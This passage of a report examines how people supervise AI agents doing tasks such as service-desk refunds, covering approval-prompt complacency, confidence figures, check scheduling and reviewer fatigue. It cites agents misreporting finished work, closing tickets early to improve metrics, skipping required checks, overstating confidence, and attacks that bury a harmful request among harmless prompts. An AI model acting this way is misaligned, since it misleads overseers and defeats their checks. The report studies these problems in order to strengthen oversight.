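Complacency would produce this pattern, since each harmless prompt gives people more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Differences between testers could also produce it. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who read least from the start.

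The setting probably made testers less careful than they would be at work. They were using an environment built for the study, had no code of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could matter. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation concerned the prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so it apparently expects careful reviewers to do better than a 13.6 per cent detection rate.

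The company also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to announce the automatic check, and an agent that stops less often gets more use. The experiment had more than a thousand testers, too many for the low figure to be due to chance, but an independent group might have chosen a different task or a less obvious command.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade any harm. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. So people with something to lose also let harmful actions through. Flagged sessions are unusual, so the figure does not show how often this happens overall.

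In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic treats the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97 per cent of the actions if 97 per cent were fine. But the high approval rate and the low detection rate in the experiment together make habit a likely explanation.

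People seem to engage more with plans than with action prompts. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the work starts, while an action prompt often interrupts other work to show a line of code. But the 39 per cent is not evidence that people are good at finding flaws in plans, because programmers may also reject a sound plan after changing their minds or because they prefer a different approach. Most participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted the flawed plans.

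Requiring approval can cost more than it saves when supervisors catch few errors. In the earlier refund example, a review cost £1 and paid for itself only if the supervisor caught at least 44 per cent of errors. At a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, each review would save about 31p on average, and at 5 per cent about 11p. A supervisor who clicks without reading spends less than £1 of working time, but the customer still waits longer for the refund.

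### The mistakes people expect to miss

Testers could read the dangerous command, but other failures are less visible. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected or wanted. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds and called the list MANDATE. The kinds include ignoring an instruction, taking a consequential step without asking, and continuing to run without making progress.

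The researchers then asked 73 experienced users of agents to each rate written examples of five kinds of failure for how severe they were and how easy they would be to notice. People tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The severe failures that people expected to miss included bypassing a security control, failing to ask before a consequential step and misreporting completed work.

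These ratings are opinions about imagined cases, and nobody measured whether people would miss the failures in practice. The ratings of severity and difficulty of noticing are probably not independent. People may judge a failure more severe because it is hard to notice, since an unnoticed mistake can go on doing damage. Such failures deserve a supervisor's attention whether or not this explains the ratings.

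Experience is an unreliable guide to these failures because people can report only the ones they noticed. Participants who reported experiencing a failure rated it as easier to notice than participants who only thought it plausible did. Some of them may have learned what to look for, but anyone who had encountered the failure without noticing it would have ended up in the second group.

People also forget much of what they have noticed. Before they saw the examples, participants described an occasion when an agent had let them down. Only half gave a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. A manager who asks supervisors what goes wrong with an agent will probably get an incomplete list too, and would do better to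 ask about specific failures.

One post described a customer support agent whose operators measured how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Mittal and colleagues class this as "deceptive optimization", which covers apparent success that misses the real aim, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. The evidence is the researchers' paraphrase of an anonymous post, so it shows only that this may happen.

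If it did happen, a supervisor would have had little chance of noticing. Resolution times would have improved, which looks like good work, and closed tickets normally drop out of the queue. The first sign would have been a customer writing in again. An organization that measures its agent by closed tickets should also count how many customers come back with the same problem.

Mistakes are also hard to notice when an agent misreports its work. About 10 per cent of the failures in the Reddit posts involved an agent giving a false account of what it had done. In one, the agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. The pizza order went wrong in the same way. To catch these errors, a supervisor has to compare the agent's account with the order, payment or booking itself. The tool results in a trace are more useful for this than the agent's summary,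 because ordinary software produced them.

### Complacency among service staff

The experiments by Le and Kunz come closest to the work of a service desk. Across six studies, 1,370 participants imagined doing a job such as handling refunds or warranty claims. They read the facts of a case and then checked an AI-written text about it, which usually contained a planted error. Some participants read that they had to check the text thoroughly and justify their decision to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough.

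In one study of 160 retail workers, an AI's summary of customer reviews included a claim that customers liked the choice of colours, although none of the reviews mentioned colours. Participants who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of complacency, and each extra point on that measure multiplied the odds of accepting the false summary by about 1.7. Years of retail experience made no measurable difference to complacency.

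In another study, an AI's report to the finance department about a refund request left out the missing charger the customer had reported. Feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency only among people who had complicated instructions and a heavy workload, conditions similar to those at a busy service desk. This fits the older account of complacency, in which people take attention away from the machine when they need it elsewhere.

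Working in a team may make some people less willing to check an AI's work. In a study about scheduling appointments at a clinic, complacent people were less willing to check if they had read that they depended on colleagues, but not if they had read that they worked alone. Le and Kunz suggest that people in a team assume somebody else will check. A shop where several supervisors share one queue could have the same problem unless each ticket has a named reviewer.

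The evidence that accountability reduces complacency is weaker than the experimental design suggests. Le and Kunz assigned participants' instructions, but their main analyses compared participants by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. Participants also read that they had several urgent tasks but did not have to do them, so their workload was hypothetical.

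In the warranty study, the AI's letter blamed the customer's electricity supply, although a technician's report had suggested a fault inside the television. People read that the company would judge them either on following its procedure or on results. More complacent people were more inclined to go along with wrong AI output if they expected to be judged on procedure, but complacency made no clear difference among those who expected to be judged on results.

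Holding supervisors accountable only for results could backfire with agents that act under a policy. A false-pass has the right result but a missing step, which these supervisors would have no reason to look for. The warranty study planted a different kind of error, a wrong conclusion, which someone concerned about results has good reason to look for. Nobody has tested which kind of accountability helps people find false-passes.

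### From code to customers

No study has measured how often service supervisors notice the mistakes of an AI agent that takes actions. The best evidence comes from studies of programmers, office workers using a web browser, and people who imagined having a service job. Some differences between these settings and a service desk suggest that supervisors would notice more mistakes than the people studied, and others suggest they would notice fewer.

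Anthropic's testers missed a plainly dangerous command, and mistakes in service work may be harder to see. "Refund £60" looks ordinary unless the supervisor knows the limit and whether a manager has approved the refund. Supervisors who rarely handle refunds themselves may also lose some of the knowledge they need to judge them.

On the other hand, a service agent has few tools and repeats the same few actions, so a supervisor can learn what a normal refund looks like much more easily than a programmer can learn every possible command. A prompt for a refund can also show the limit, the amount and any approval side by side, which isn't possible for an arbitrary line of code. And unlike the paid testers, supervisors deal with real customers, who complain when something goes wrong. But customers are less likely to complain about a refund that was too generous, or about not receiving a notice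 they didn't know they were owed.

The tendency to approve out of habit probably carries over from programming to service desks, because it depends on a long series of prompts that are nearly all harmless. Service desks have such prompts too, often more of them than a programmer sees. The exact rates probably don't carry over, so it would be a mistake to use 13.6 per cent as the supervisor's detection rate in a calculation about refunds.

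A shop can use a version of Anthropic's method to measure how often its supervisors notice mistakes. Its software could occasionally show a supervisor a made-up refund that breaks the policy, and block the payment whatever the supervisor clicks. A hundred of these, spread over several months, would provide as many errors as the audit of more than 3,300 real tickets in the earlier example. The made-up cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including false-passes, because supervisors who catch a £6,000 refund for a kettle may still miss a £60 one.

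## Does it help to show how uncertain the agent is?

A supervisor who can't read every trace closely would catch more mistakes by reading the traces most likely to contain them. An agent could help identify these by showing how confident it is, with a figure such as "82 per cent confident" or a sentence such as "I'm not sure this is the right order". This works only if the agent's confidence is lower on bad work than on good work, and if supervisors respond sensibly to that confidence.

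### Four kinds of doubt about one kettle

An agent is uncertain when its information leaves more than one possibility open. In the kettle case, this can happen in at least four ways.

| What is in doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of the case | The customer bought two kettles and doesn't say which one arrived damaged | The order record or a photograph |
| What the customer wants | "Please sort this out" could mean a refund or a replacement | A question to the customer |
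| How the policy applies | The £50 limit could cover each payment or the whole order | A manager's ruling |
| Whether the action worked | The refund tool stops responding, so the money may or may not have gone | The payment record |

The agent could report "70 per cent confident" in any of these cases, but each needs a different response. If the refund tool has stopped responding and the supervisor just tells the agent to try again, the shop may refund the customer twice.

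In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) divide the sources of uncertainty differently, but they also argue that a single number can't show which response is needed. Their list includes uncertainty that accumulates over a task as later steps build on earlier mistakes.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This takes little extra work, but the model generates the rating like any other text, so it need not match how often the agent is right.

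Another method is to run the same ticket several times and count how often the agent reaches the same decision. If eight of ten runs propose a £60 refund, the agreement rate is 80 per cent. Each run has to stop before any money is paid, and ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. This method also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always misreads the refund limit, all ten runs will agree on the wrong answer. Software also has to decide which runs count as the same, for example whether two refunds of £30 match one of £60.

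A third method uses a separate predictor, trained on past runs whose results are known. It can read either the trace or the numbers inside the model as it works. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built predictors that read the internal numbers of agents working with databases, Python and a computer's command line. These predicted success better than methods based on the agents' output. However, the models were small, and a shop that rents a model from a large AI company usually can't see its internal numbers. A predictor also learns the definition of success used in its training data, so if the shop's data record only final results, it will treat false-passes as good work.

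### What makes a figure calibrated

An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches the agent's success rate, so that 80 per cent of the tickets marked 80 per cent turn out right. Calibrated reliance is different because it describes what the supervisor does, not the agent's figures.

| Stated confidence | Tickets | Right | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
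| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |

This agent is overconfident at every confidence level. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of tickets, is 7 points. The confidence figures are still useful because the agent is right less often on tickets where its confidence is lower.

An agent that reported 80 per cent confidence on every ticket would be perfectly calibrated, since 800 of the 1,000 are right, but the supervisor could not tell which tickets to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The agent in the table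 scores about 0.71.

### Ten steps at 95 per cent

An agent's confidence in each step can overstate its chance of completing the whole task. If a task has ten independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A supervisor who sees "95 per cent" next to every line of a trace could easily expect a much higher chance.

The steps are rarely independent, though, so ten steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time can give a task success rate anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. The rate is 95 per cent if one misunderstanding causes all the failures, because they then happen in the same runs. It falls to 50 per cent if no run contains more than one failure, because the ten 5 per cent chances add up. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a two-step example, and note that it assumes a failed step ruins the task. An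 agent that retries a failed lookup may succeed more often than the product of the step success rates.

Step figures also can't warn of a step the agent left out, because the trace has no line to attach a low figure to.

### Do agents' figures predict their success?

The clearest recent test comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 difficult software tasks. For each agent, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first one's chance of success before the work began, during it or after reading the finished code. In one version, the researchers instructed the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

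| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident, and the estimates barely separated good code from bad. Estimates made before the code existed were slightly better than those made afterwards, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code raised the later estimates. Plausible work misled people in much the same way in the experiments on noticing mistakes.

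Claude's confidence fell during the work on tasks that succeeded as well as on those that failed, so a drop was not a useful warning either. Its average estimate went from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters.

Looking for bugs roughly doubled the cost, but it reduced the share of failed tasks given a 70 per cent or higher chance of success from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so a simple correction to the original estimates would have worked as well.

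These models date from late 2025, and service work may be easier to judge. The most encouraging evidence for a service desk is the earlier finding by Rabanser and colleagues that newer models' confidence ratings after each task had become better at distinguishing success from failure on airline tasks, though not on general ones. But τ-bench's scoring does not catch tasks that were wrongly marked as passed, so a confident agent that skipped an identity check could still look well calibrated.

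Confidence figures may also be least useful when a supervisor most needs them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) paired 23 experts with 16 AI agents in a quiz game. When the person and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to useless for telling which answers were right. The forum post *Does confidence gating work?* describes a small test of two older models, in which confidence was informative for answering questions but of little value for programming.

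Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success better than a much cruder signal, the number of steps taken so far. Their agent, based on a 2024 model, searched for answers to 300 questions and estimated its chance of success at each step. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.56 for the step count alone. Adjusting the estimates to match past success rates cut the calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the AUROC at 0.59. A service team could likewise correct an agent's average overconfidence without getting any better at identifying which tickets are wrong.

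The total length of the run was more informative. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13 per cent of those that reached the six-step limit. Nobody knows the total length while a run is in progress, so Lin and colleagues rightly exclude it from live monitoring. A supervisor reviewing closed tickets does know it, and could start with the tickets that had unusually long runs.

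### Can training make the figures better?

An agent's tools affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers to one set of general knowledge questions rose from 88 to 95 per cent after it was trained to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the figure from 97 to 89 per cent. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns unreliable material that looks like support, while code gives definite feedback. In service work, reading policy documents is probably more like search, and checking whether a payment went through is more like running code. If so, an agent's confidence deserves more suspicion when it interprets a policy than when it reports that a payment went through.

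Xuan and colleagues rewarded small search agents for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. This cut calibration error by up to 68 per cent, and the agents' confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tried a similar approach with a small model that carried out tasks in text-based simulated worlds. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but the study did not establish that it could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This could help a shop identify kinds of ticket that need more review, but it wouldn't help a supervisor tell which of two similar refunds went wrong.

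Training can also make an agent overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent whose maker earns more when people delegate to it, and finds that a language model in this role severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. A supplier that charges for each ticket its agent closes would have a similar incentive to make the agent sound sure.

### How people respond to displayed doubt

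Before 2025, researchers mainly studied displays of confidence with AI advice rather than agents. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while more impersonal wording had less effect. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang adapted that experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), asking 192 people difficult medical questions. Each person saw an AI's answers, half of them wrong, with one of four displays, and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

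| What the display marked as uncertain | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 17% |
| The whole answer | 55% | 23% |
| Each reasoning step | 52% | 18% |
| Individual words | 57% | 11% |

None of the displays reduced overreliance. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, so they rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. The other differences in agreement could be due to chance. Accuracy stayed between 62 and 66 per cent, with no clear difference between the groups, and the displays did not measurably change how long people took.

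People who saw the display of reasoning steps, however, clicked on links for about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. The researchers think the display may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the same AI generated both the answer and the doubts about it, so people were replacing an outside check with the AI's assessment of its own answer.

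Other experiments had more success in reducing overreliance. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often when they could see the AI's confidence. In a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues (discussed in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer also reduced overreliance, but it made people reject more correct answers.

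Differences in how accurate the confidence figures were probably explain some of this disagreement. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. On the eight puzzles where right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where these labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

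Misleading confidence labels made people's decisions worse. People were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labelled high confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one with low confidence, they mostly kept their own. Everyone saw advice with a label, so the experiment shows that labels influence people but not whether showing labels is better than showing none. The labels meant to match the advice's accuracy also did so every time, which no real agent's confidence figures could do.

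### What does "85 per cent confident" mean?

People interpret confidence percentages in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young users of AI chatbots. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. A supervisor who thinks the figure means the answer has been checked will look less closely than one who reads it as the chance that the answer is right.

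Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Some saw no indicator, while others saw sources, a label, a percentage or a sentence expressing confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, given that the high and low percentages were 85 and 30. But the participants judged only one answer each and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to pay attention. When they learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the answer had been marked as high confidence.

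Verbal expressions of confidence can also mislead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that models writing in English are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. An agent that writes "this customer is definitely eligible" may therefore need more checking, although the wording discourages it. But expressions of doubt don't necessarily annoy people. In *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026), an online experiment and a field study of how people verify AI output found positive effects on user experience.

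None of these experiments tested people supervising an agent whose actions took effect. The closest test used a redesigned trace from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which marked doubtful requirements with yellow question marks and made several other changes. Together, these changes did not help people find more errors.

### When a warning is worth showing

Warnings help if they separate good actions from bad ones well enough to change what the supervisor checks. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 refunds are wrong. Each review costs £1, reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the refunds they check, and each error caught saves £75. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds therefore gains £350. Suppose the agent marks 200 refunds as doubtful, and these include 22 of the 30 errors. Reviewing only those 200 gains £790. If the agent instead marks 200 refunds at random, they will contain about six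 errors, and reviewing only the marked refunds will gain about £70, compared with £350 for reviewing them all.

The useful warnings in this example have an AUROC of about 0.77, well above any score in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Agents may do better on routine refunds than on difficult programming, but a shop would have to measure that.

The supervisor also has to be able to check what the agent is unsure about. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

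Even an explicit warning may not be enough. Ma and colleagues asked their 20 professionals to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The instructions warned that the data did not show who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute. In 11 of the 15 submissions with a working model, the agent built its substitute from the same information the model used to make its predictions. These models looked accurate because they were predicting their own inputs. People with more data science expertise were more likely to investigate such assumptions, while novices struggled to evaluate the agent's work.

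A warning is easier to check if it states the specific doubt and includes the evidence. In the kettle case, a useful warning could read, "The policy doesn't say whether the £50 limit covers each payment or the whole order; this refund assumes each payment." The supervisor can settle that question or take it to a manager, whereas "82 per cent confident" gives them nothing to look up. If a record can settle the question, such as whether a manager gave approval, ordinary software should check the record instead of showing a warning.

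Confidence figures are most likely to mislead when the agent has skipped a step, because a high figure can reassure the supervisor about a check that never happened. They are also easy to ignore if nearly every ticket is marked 95 per cent, just as people click through approval prompts. An organization can test its agent's figures before showing them to anyone by recording them for a few weeks, then auditing a sample at each level of confidence for both result and procedure. If tickets marked 95 per cent are wrong as often as those marked 70 per cent, displaying the figures would only direct supervisors to the wrong tickets.

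## When should an agent stop and ask, and how easy should it be to overrule?

An agent that stops after every step gives its supervisor the most chances to catch a mistake, but the stops use up the time the organization hoped to save. If the agent stops only at the end, the organization saves that time when all goes well, but the supervisor doesn't discover an early mistake until the whole task is finished.

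Developers often use a fixed rule to decide when an agent should ask. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent consults a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is above what it may spend by itself. The £60 kettle refund meets the last condition because the limit is £50. The condition about irreversible actions is harder to apply at a service desk, because a sent e-mail can't be unsent. An agent that followed it strictly would ask before every e-mail to a customer, which would mean asking on nearly every ticket.

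Agents can follow such a rule when the policy is short and explicit. One part of *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models a written policy and a task with an action that could need approval, such as permanently deleting a file. The models acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. Some made the opposite mistake and asked again after the person had approved. A shop's policy is usually much longer, so its agent first has to work out which rule applies.

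### Timing the checks

A fixed rule applies to one action at a time and doesn't show how to space checks over a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked seeing the work only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

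When something went wrong, these people mostly went through the same cycle:

1. Confirm: check whether the work so far is right.
2. Diagnose: if it isn't, return to the last point known to be right and inspect each step until the first wrong one.
3. Correct: tell the agent what it did wrong.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

The model gives each stage a time and each step a chance of success. Once one step is wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If each stage takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

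T(i, j) = confirm + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from i + 1 to *j*, and

- *S* is the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to *j* are right, which is the product of their success chances.
- *F(m)* is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one.
- *V(j)* is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*, with later checks in the best places.

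Confirming the agent's work always takes the person time. If the work is right, only the rest of the task remains. If it is wrong, the person must also find and explain the first error, wait for the agent to repeat the affected steps, and continue from the last correct point.

Each *V* depends on later ones, so the program works backwards. It starts at the last step, where *V* is zero because nothing remains after it. It then finds the best next check from each earlier step in turn, back to the first.

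### Five steps, worked backwards

In the researchers' example, the five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The researchers leave out correction time because every error has to be corrected no matter when it is found.

After step 4, only step 5 remains. The person confirms it, and 15 per cent of the time must also inspect it, have it redone and check it again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53 units.

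After step 3, the person can either check once at the end or also check after step 4. With a single check at the end, there are three possibilities:

| Result | Chance | Time after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 4 and 5 are right | 72.25% | 0 |
| Step 4 is wrong | 15% | 1 to inspect, 2 to redo, then V(3) |
| Step 4 is right, step 5 is wrong | 12.75% | 2 to inspect, 1 to redo, then V(4) |

The expected time is therefore V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), or 2.39 units. Adding a check after step 4 raises it to 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39), or 2.96 units. The extra check takes more time than it saves, so the person should let the agent finish both steps.

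In Zhou and colleagues' published schedule, the best checks after step 1 come after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the person reviews the early, error-prone steps one at a time and the last two together. Their formula doesn't quite reproduce this schedule. With the same inputs, it gives 3.22 units for going straight from step 2 to step 5 and 3.67 for stopping at step 3. The schedule and the formula match on the last stretch, so the example is a better guide to the method than to exactly where the earlier checks should go.

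The researchers also varied the agent's reliability in a simulated 16-step task. When the agent got each step right 70 per cent of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99 per cent, the best schedule had a single check at the end.

### Does the schedule save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person checked the agent's work on the model's schedule in some trials and only at the end in others. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81 per cent) preferred it.

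Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. The schedule cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Each check was also about 38 per cent quicker, because people had fewer steps to review.

The test favoured frequent checking because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. A shop's agent that gets 97 per cent of its refunds right would have far less reason to stop for checks. If each refund takes four steps, 97 per cent overall means more than 99 per cent per step, so under the model the best policy would probably be to check only at the end.

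Checking at the end is too late for a refund, though, because the shop may be unable to recover its money. The model covers only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions as a later extension. A shop could use the schedule for the steps leading up to a payment and add a fixed check just before the payment.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people recognise an error whenever the agent asks them to look. If a supervisor approves work that contains a mistake, the model counts everything up to that point as correct, so when the problem surfaces, the search for its cause starts after the mistake in the trace. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, few people refused a dangerous command, so a schedule that assumes perfect detection could give much less protection than the model predicts.

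The position of the checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than checks placed at random with the best frequency. A shop that doesn't know its agent's success rate at each step could probably get most of the benefit by trying a few frequencies and timing the results.

### One reviewer, many prompts

A service supervisor usually has to divide attention among several agents or tickets, which a schedule for one task does not account for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. It can also work on other parts of its task while it waits.

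They prove that no rule applied to each task separately can always be best, because the loss from asking a question depends on which other questions are waiting. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, since it loses little by waiting. In the kettle case, it could request the manager's approval and draft the e-mail in the meantime. Agents can also withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. In 864 invented cases, the researchers' method had average losses 18 to 31 per cent lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. Like the checking schedule, it assumes that the person always answers correctly.

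People are less reliable when they have too much to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if a reviewer's attention wears out. A program gives each of 125 proposed coding actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

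| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions improves protection only up to a point, after which the extra prompts tire the reviewer and more dangerous actions get through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones. With a strict threshold and a reviewer whose capacity was 25, adding 50 harmless actions gave the harmful one a 40 per cent chance of getting through.

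No people took part, and Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. The percentages don't apply to a service desk either, because about two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, while most refunds are fine. The general point still matters for an organization that plans to have every action approved: a supervisor who reviews fewer actions may catch more errors. Suppose an agent handles 300 refunds in a shift and gets nine wrong. A hurried supervisor who reviews all 300 and catches 20 per cent of the errors will stop about two. If software picks out 100 refunds that contain six of the errors, and the supervisor then has time to catch 60 per cent of those, they will stop between three and four.

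Evidence from real reviewers is suggestive but hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

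The researchers see the fall in comments as a sign that people were checking less. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code needs fewer comments. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, we can't tell from these figures whether people commented less because of fatigue or because the code had improved.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organizations set a maximum load for each reviewer and slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers when the queue exceeds it. Wang, Liu and Wang describe a different response at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. If this reduces escalations, customers wait less, but the agents get more freedom when fewer people are available to notice mistakes.

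### Approving a plan, an action or a draft

The number of prompts also depends on what the supervisor approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a plan instead of prompting at each step. The coding agent Devin asks people to approve its plan at the start and then the finished code.

| Approval of | Can stop | Can miss |
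|---|---|---|
| A plan | A wrong approach, such as a refund for a customer who wants a replacement | Anything the agent later does differently |
| A single action | A wrong amount or recipient | A problem that depends on earlier steps |
| A draft that software submits after consent | A mistake in the final form | A check or notice left out along the way |

Plans take the least effort to review because there is only one per task. But the agent could write "get the manager's approval" in its plan for the kettle refund and never get it. A draft shows the supervisor what the agent produced, and ordinary software can then submit that exact draft. But the customer may still have missed a required notice, as CXBench's comparison of the two ways of submitting a form showed.

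Some systems require approval only for the final step. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computing jobs. In the default mode, an agent can edit files in the user's project without asking, but it always needs approval to submit a job, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. A shop could similarly let its agent prepare a refund without asking but require one approval before the agent pays it.

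A prompt can describe a single action accurately and still leave out the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains forbidden data. If the shop's £50 limit applies to the whole order, a second £30 refund for the kettle would look just as harmless.

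Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 32 |
| Those details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 44 |
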